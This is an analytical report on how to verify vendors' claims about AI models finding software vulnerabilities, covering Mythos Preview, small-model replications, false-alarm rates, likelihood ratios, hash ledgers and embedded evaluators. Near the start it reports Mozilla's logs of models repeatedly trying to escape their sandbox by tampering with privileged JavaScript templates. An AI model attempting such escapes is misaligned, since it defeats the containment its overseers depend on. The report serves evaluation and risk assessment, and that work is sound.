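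In the same article, Mozilla says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the change was in speed and volume. Mozilla works with Anthropic and had early access to the model. Its account confirms hundreds of flaws but gives no figures for runs, cost or rejected findings, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

Mozilla does describe one kind of failure. Its logs contain many attempts by the models to escape the sandbox by tampering with shared templates for JavaScript objects in Firefox's privileged main process. Security researchers had previously escaped this way, but Mozilla had since locked the templates, which stopped the models' attempts.

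Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to search a staging copy of AISI's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### AISLE's small models and the problem of search

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities using several companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe the choice of model matters little. Fort made that case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of news of the launch, using two of Anthropic's showcase flaws and a set of small, cheap models.

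One flaw, in FreeBSD, was 17 years old and gave an attacker full control of any machine running the system's file-sharing service. As in Thumbline's overflow, the code copied a stranger's data into a 128-byte space without checking the length. Fort gave eight models the faulty function and told them which data came from the network. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors. Another classified the code as robust.

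One objection is that Fort had done most of the searching for the small models. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, and Mythos Preview had to work out where to look. A reader quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort partly agrees, and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

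Some discussions of the study left out that caveat. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that sceptics widely cited the study as proof of exaggeration. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's anecdotes with smaller models, but did not mention that AISLE had given those models the code.

Semgrep measured how the amount of code supplied affects whether models find the FreeBSD flaw. It ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eight times each on the whole file and eight times each on the flawed function alone. The models named that function as their main finding in 2 of the 24 whole-file runs and all 24 function-only runs.

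A better procedure can recover some of that loss. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a workflow that splits the code into chunks for the model to review. Using this workflow, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw every time, but neither got more than partial results on Anthropic's examples in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. These results support Fort's argument that the system around the model matters a great deal, but they don't show how these models would do on undiscovered flaws.

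None of this is strong evidence for or against Anthropic's claim about exploits. The FreeBSD overflow leaves room for about 304 bytes of an attacker's data, but the full attack needs more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. When Fort gave his models the problem, none proposed that solution. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but he didn't test them.

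Semgrep, like AISLE, has a commercial interest in its result. It found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the places to look, which is how its own product works, and called the finding "surprising (but not unwelcome to Semgrep)".

### Flaws reported in patched code

After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the old and repaired versions. All 18 runs on the old code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported a flaw. In most of these false reports, the models claimed that an attacker could bypass the new check by supplying a negative length, but the code stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

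The false-alarm rate on the repaired code was therefore 67%. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, a tool with this rate that caught all ten would flag about 6,670 functions. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired functions still look much like vulnerable ones and the prompt encouraged the models to find something.

Schneier and Lie cited results like Fort's as a reason to doubt Mythos. But Fort didn't test Mythos, and the models he tested, unlike Anthropic's system, could not run the code to check their answers.

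Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, shows how much a filter can help. It describes a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and reviews each finding several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Both tests included three of the same models.

| Test | Found the flaw in the old code | Reported it in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
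| Function alone, six models | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Whole file with the scanner, six models | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Function alone, the three shared models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file with the scanner, the three shared models | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner had somewhat lower recall but raised far fewer false alarms. However, Fort counted only reports of this flaw, so a model could have raised other false alarms about the repaired file and still passed.

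### A search of the whole kernel

Fort also answered the objection about search by running the scanner on all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on known flaws cost less than $100 in total.

Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort ranked them by the model's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. He reports that "a number" of these were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing service confirmed one bug and agreed to fix it. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory error when Fort published.

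A very cheap model can find real, unknown bugs without anyone pointing it to the right function. This falls well short of matching Mythos Preview, which found a way to take over the machine. Fort tested the well-known FreeBSD flaw separately and doesn't say where it would have ranked among the hundreds of findings, and nobody would have looked at it if it had come 200th.

An independent rerun suggests this is a real worry. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but it turned up on a second attempt, among many false positives.

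AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested more directly how widely available these abilities are by comparing models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network. That put it four to seven months behind the leading models, and still behind Mythos Preview. A full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Opus model.

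If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps. Fort's claim that finding flaws no longer requires a restricted model holds for some flaws, but his tests do little to undermine Anthropic's lead in long attacks and difficult exploits.

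### A rival's test of Mythos itself

In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep later tested Mythos against Semgrep's own list of 144 confirmed flaws. The flaws were missing permission checks that let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of them, a recall of 13.9%. Its precision was 80%, which implies that it reported about 25 flaws, five of them wrongly.

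The recall is the more useful figure, because vendors can seldom measure it. It is close to the 13% that Semgrep reported for Opus 4.8 in June, so Mythos's skill with memory errors may not carry over to this kind of flaw. The precision is below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but 25 reports of one type of flaw can't disprove a rate based on more than 6,000 reviewed findings of many types. Semgrep also used a language model to judge Mythos's answers but a fixed matching rule for the other models. It ran Mythos inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

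## Standards of verification for use in risk assessment

Semgrep, AISI and Anthropic's reviewers all measured Mythos Preview. Anyone deciding whether to restrict such a model has to judge how much each figure should change their estimate of the danger. That depends on how much more likely the published claim would be if the model had the dangerous ability than if it lacked it. Even an impressive claim should not change the estimate if the vendor would have published it either way.

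### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(claim | the system has the ability) / P(claim | the system lacks it)

Here P(claim | …) is the probability of seeing the claim under each assumption. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger by the ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

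Suppose a vendor announces that its AI system took over a well-defended server. An assessor wants to know whether the system succeeds on one such server in five, which would be dangerous, or on one in fifty. (A real system's success rate could fall anywhere in between, but using two values simplifies the arithmetic.) The assessor starts with a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, that the rate is one in five.

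The vendor tried 20 servers and would have announced any success. The dangerous system would succeed at least once in 98.8% of such trials, and the weaker one in 33.2%. An announced success is therefore about three times as likely if the system is the dangerous one, which brings the odds that it is to 1 to 1. Publishing the results of all 20 attempts would change those odds.

| What the vendor publishes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
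|---|---|---|
| At least one success, attempts not stated | 3.0 | 50% |
| 1 success in 20 attempts | 0.21 | 7% |
| 2 successes in 20 attempts | 2.6 | 46% |
| 4 successes in 20 attempts | 389 | 99% |

If the announced success was the only one, the headline alone doubles the assessor's estimate, while the full record cuts it to less than a third. The headline also becomes less informative as the vendor tries more servers. With 200 servers, even the weaker system would succeed at least once 98% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.02.

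The ratio of 389 in the last row is too high because it assumes the successes were real. If there were a 1% chance that a faulty validator would have credited the weaker system with four successes, the ratio would fall to about 21, and the probability of danger to just under 90%. Each standard of verification rules out one such alternative explanation, and the most likely one remaining limits how strong the claim can be as evidence.

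An assessor can multiply the likelihood ratios from several claims only if the claims are independent. A vendor's count, a news story that repeats it and a catalogue entry based on the story count as one piece of evidence. For this kind of work, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how each probability depends on the others. It also recommends tests with a clear design and scoring method, ideally open to inspection. Without such tests, an assessor has to guess both probabilities in the ratio.

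### Standards for the search itself

Fixing the targets in advance stops a vendor from choosing easy ones or quietly dropping those where the system failed. DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge. According to Zhang and colleagues, the contest took two years and more than 100 collaborating organisations, and the organisers still needed a semifinal and three unscored rounds to find problems in the design. A vendor searching open-source software can fix its targets with almost no effort by writing down the list of projects before the first run. Researchers who find a promising project partway through can still search it, as long as they report it separately.

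Counting every attempt also takes little work, since computers log runs anyway. Heelan did it alone for his hundred runs of o3. The count should include trial runs with discarded prompts and older versions of the model, which are easy to forget. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes questions about unreported tests of earlier versions and about the "file drawer" of disappointing results left unpublished. The main obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing information among the commercially sensitive things the company can't share publicly, and a vendor could argue that this covers the number of tokens used in a search. A rounded total, confirmed by an outsider, would be enough for most purposes.

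A log of human actions shows how much help a system described as "autonomous" received. It should cover every point where people can intervene, from building the tool to finishing an exploit, and record how many minutes each action took. The 2026 campus contest had such a log, while DARPA locked teams out of their own systems, which leaves much less to log. Keeping a log takes staff time and may expose how a product works, but a published summary by type of action would reveal little.

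### Standards for counting the findings

A random sample prevents a vendor from sending reviewers only its best findings. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate lacks this protection because the reviewing firms looked at the most severe findings first. Reviewers should also work blind, without seeing the model's severity rating or knowing which tool produced the report, because they tend to defer to a confident report or to the company that pays them. The organisers can also mix in reports about code that has already been repaired. If reviewers approve many of those, their other approvals are weak evidence that the findings are real.

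The work required is modest, since Anthropic's firms could review a sample of 300 in about 11 days at their recent pace. Parts of the method are already in use. Schloegel and colleagues checked the CVE claims in a random sample of papers, and Agarwal hid the finder's reasoning from some reviewers.

Removing duplicates stops one mistake in the code from counting several times. Most of the time goes into comparing root causes, which models can now speed up. A vendor should publish its totals before and after removing duplicates, as Cloudflare did, along with the rule it used to identify them.

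Verdicts from maintainers are the best protection against a vendor counting vulnerabilities by its own definition, but they take up volunteers' time. A vendor could reduce this burden by asking for verdicts on only a random sample and paying maintainers for their time. The verdicts need several categories, as in curl's published list, so that an assessor can tell false reports from real bugs that the maintainers chose not to count as vulnerabilities.

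### Comparisons and reruns

Comparing an AI system's results with those of older tools shows how much the AI added. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for DARPA's final with a fuzzing test that cost $450, and few checks provide as much information at that price.

Testing human experts costs far more than testing a model. If ten experts each spent the estimated 20 hours on AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, they would cost $30,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, while ten runs of an Opus model cost about $850. This difference may be why comparisons with human experts are often missing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about AI ability in academic papers, argues that readers can't fully interpret a result without a human baseline on tasks where they would expect one. A fair report of an equal-budget comparison would give both time and money, because a human team might win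 if both sides have one day and lose if both have $500.

Independent reruns catch lucky results, as well as errors that the original team shares with its own validator. AISI runs its own tests on companies' models, and clearbluejar reran AISLE's scanner with different models. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that for outside evaluators, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Reruns are hard because the vendor has to keep the exact version of the model available, and Mythos Preview's results changed within weeks under the same name. Once a flaw is public, the model may also have had access to a description of it, so a good rerun uses new targets of the same kind.

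### What a hash proves

A hash lets a vendor commit to a claim about an unpatched flaw without revealing it. Anthropic uses the hash function SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a fingerprint of 128 characters. Changing the number of colours that crash the library from 300 to 301 in a report on Thumbline would produce a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same fingerprint.

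Anthropic publishes more about each finding in its ledger as disclosure proceeds:

1. Before it tells the maintainer, it publishes only the hash and a commitment date.
2. After it sends the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw.

Anyone can then hash the released details and compare the result with the old ledger entry. A match proves that Anthropic didn't change the text after publishing the hash. To verify when the text was written, an outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger, because the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Withdrawn findings keep their hash and date, so anyone who saved an entry can tell if Anthropic later removes it.

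A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real, because a false report can be fingerprinted too. It also doesn't show that anyone recorded the failures, because the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which excludes runs that found nothing.

Vendors could make more use of hashes. Before a search, a vendor could publish the hash of its target list, with random characters added to the list so that nobody can guess a few famous projects and confirm the guess. It could also include the hash of the previous log in each run's log, so that removing a failed run later would break the chain of hashes. The vendor could still make extra runs outside the chain, and catching those would require someone to compare the logs with its computing bills.

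*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the evaluation tools that cloud companies sell and found that trust in their reports depends on the developer's honesty. No vendor offered results that a third party could verify cryptographically.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some claims are too sensitive even for delayed publication. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

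Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). He did not describe how the NCSC had checked it, so his confirmation is weaker evidence than a replication by a team that started from scratch.

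The agencies also have an interest in the outcome, because they had been urging organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards for years. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". But the two companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and hard to explain if they had found nothing. Two rival companies and two governments would also have to be wrong or dishonest about the same thing for the claim to be false. The likelihood ratio in favour of the weaknesses being real is therefore very high, even though the public can't inspect them.

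The statement is poor evidence for any stronger claim because it omits the number of attempts, the cost, and how much of the work the researchers did themselves. An organisation can reasonably treat it as a reason to speed up its own migration, but can't use it to estimate how often a model will break a cipher or whether criminals with public models could do the same.

Outsiders can do much more with published results, as Anthropic's earlier work in the same field shows. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one on the HAWK digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to check. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether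 it recovered keys and signed messages of their choice. The AES result was a subtle speed-up and much harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

A company that wanted to keep a full attack on a signature algorithm secret could still prove that it had one. An outsider would supply a message and a public key, and the company would return a forged signature. This would reveal which algorithm was broken but not how, and it works only if the attack is fast enough to run. For claims that can't be tested this way, outsiders depend on somebody who has seen the evidence.

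### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, both companies have let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

A company can remove much of the evidence behind an outside reviewer's published conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. EconoTimes described this more narrowly, as a power over certain sensitive findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of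 "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, reveal that redactions had taken place and say which conclusions depended on them, but readers couldn't follow most of the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gave readers more reason to want to see it.

Even so, the arrangement produced public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish such disagreement is more useful than one from which readers only ever hear approval.

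OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions at length. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

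OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had conceded much the same in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), adding that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation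 over five years, which gives Accenture reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI's four pilots examine whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, not whether a count of vulnerabilities is correct. But evaluators with this kind of access are well placed to check hacking claims, because they could compare a published success with the logs of every run, including the failures. They could report that they saw the logs and that there were 4,000 attempts, for example, without disclosing an exploit. If a company redacted even that, readers would at least know about the redaction.

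### Reporting standards and thresholds

The most developed reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemical and biological tests, but they expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward. A report that meets the standard gives, among other things:

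- the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result
- a human baseline, or a reason for not having one and some other comparison
- the findings that would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the testers registered them in advance
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

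McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing an independent third party any details that are too dangerous to publish, and printing that party's statement in the report. The cryptography announcement could have included such a statement from a named reviewer, explaining what they had and hadn't checked.

STREAM covers only how well a company reports a test, and a perfectly reported test can still be weak. It is also designed for benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, which a search for unknown flaws doesn't have. A version for vulnerability claims would need extra entries for the choice of targets, duplicates, human actions and maintainers' verdicts. Medical AI has several reporting guidelines, but *Frontier Lag* found that none directly covers tests of a general-purpose model's capabilities.

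*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that regulators who rely on benchmarks should require companies to disclose how hard the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones and how those people were paid, when the test was last updated, and whether anyone checked if the model had seen the answers. It calls transparency a weak instrument but a necessary first step.

For now, the companies mostly apply their own thresholds. In response to Astra's "Critical" rating, OpenAI at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September. AISI's results came three months later, so outside evidence supported a decision OpenAI had already made. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is a harder case because Anthropic had reached a more reassuring conclusion than METR. In the White House Accord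 on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't settle who decides when a company and its reviewer disagree.

### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

An assessor doesn't need to apply every standard to every claim. An assessor can accept that a flaw exists without knowing how many attempts failed, but needs that number to estimate a success rate.

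| Claim | Minimum evidence | Permissible use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the system did this once | One case that the maintainer or another outsider has confirmed, with a record of human help | Patching, further tests, and limits on access that are cheap to reverse |
| Rate: it does this so often, or at this cost | Targets fixed in advance, all attempts counted, duplicates removed, and a blind random sample with maintainers' verdicts | Estimating an attacker's costs on similar targets, and setting risk thresholds |
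| Comparison: it does this better than something else | The evidence for a rate, for both sides, with the same targets, budget and definition of success, and an independent rerun | Deciding how much danger a release adds to what attackers already have |

Even a well-supported success rate describes only what a system can do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that measures of hacking ability don't share a common scale and don't estimate the probability of a real incident. That probability also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

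### "500 zero-days found autonomously"

Suppose a company announces that its agent has autonomously found 500 zero-days. The announcement implies that the agent worked without human help, but omits the number of attempts. The 500 zero-days turn out to be reports that passed the company's validator.

The company agrees to further checks. Removing duplicates leaves 380 findings. Maintainers then review a random sample of 100 without knowing how the agent rated them, and an auditor compares the sample with the log of human actions.

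| Test | Number in the sample of 100 | Estimate for all 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault in the code | 80 | 304 |
| Vulnerability, according to the maintainers | 30 | 114 |
| Also unknown to them before the search | 24 | 91 |
| Also found without human steering | 18 | 68 |

The headline figure of 500 was about seven times too high. The sample is small, so the true number of unknown vulnerabilities found without steering is probably between 45 and 100. If the search cost $800,000, each of these cost about $12,000 to find, while dividing by 500 would have given $1,600.

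Dismissing the announcement as marketing would also have been wrong, because an agent that finds even 45 unknown vulnerabilities without human guidance would be very useful to an attacker. It is still unclear whether the agent is better than existing tools. If fuzzers had found 60 vulnerabilities in the same projects for the same money, the company would have little basis for claiming that its agent was better, unless the agent had found flaws that the fuzzers couldn't.

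If the company had refused all these checks but a dozen of the flaws had public patches crediting its agent, the existence claim would still hold for those flaws. The number 500 would be almost no evidence of the agent's capability, because a company with a much weaker agent could have reached the same number by counting differently. But it wouldn't be a reason to think the agent is weak either. Its likelihood ratio would be near 1, so the assessor's earlier estimate would barely change.

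### False alarms and missed dangers

How sure an assessor needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution that proves unnecessary, and *L* the net loss from omitting it when the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of danger is above:

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the loss would be $100 million and either of two precautions would prevent it. A round of extra tests costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 1%. Delaying the model's release costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile above about 33%. In the example of the well-defended server, the probability of danger was 50% based on the headline alone, which is enough to justify both precautions. Based on the full record of one success in 20 attempts, it was 7%, which justifies the tests but not the delay. By hiding its failures, the vendor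 would have led the assessor to choose an unjustified $50 million delay.

False alarms waste maintainers' time on flaws that don't matter, keep defenders waiting for a tool they could have used, and make people take the next warning less seriously. These harms are hard to estimate. The harm from a missed danger is usually even harder to estimate, and is sometimes permanent. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, is often irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it the day after it discovers a danger. For a downloadable model, the assessor has to act on weaker evidence, because better evidence may arrive too late to help.
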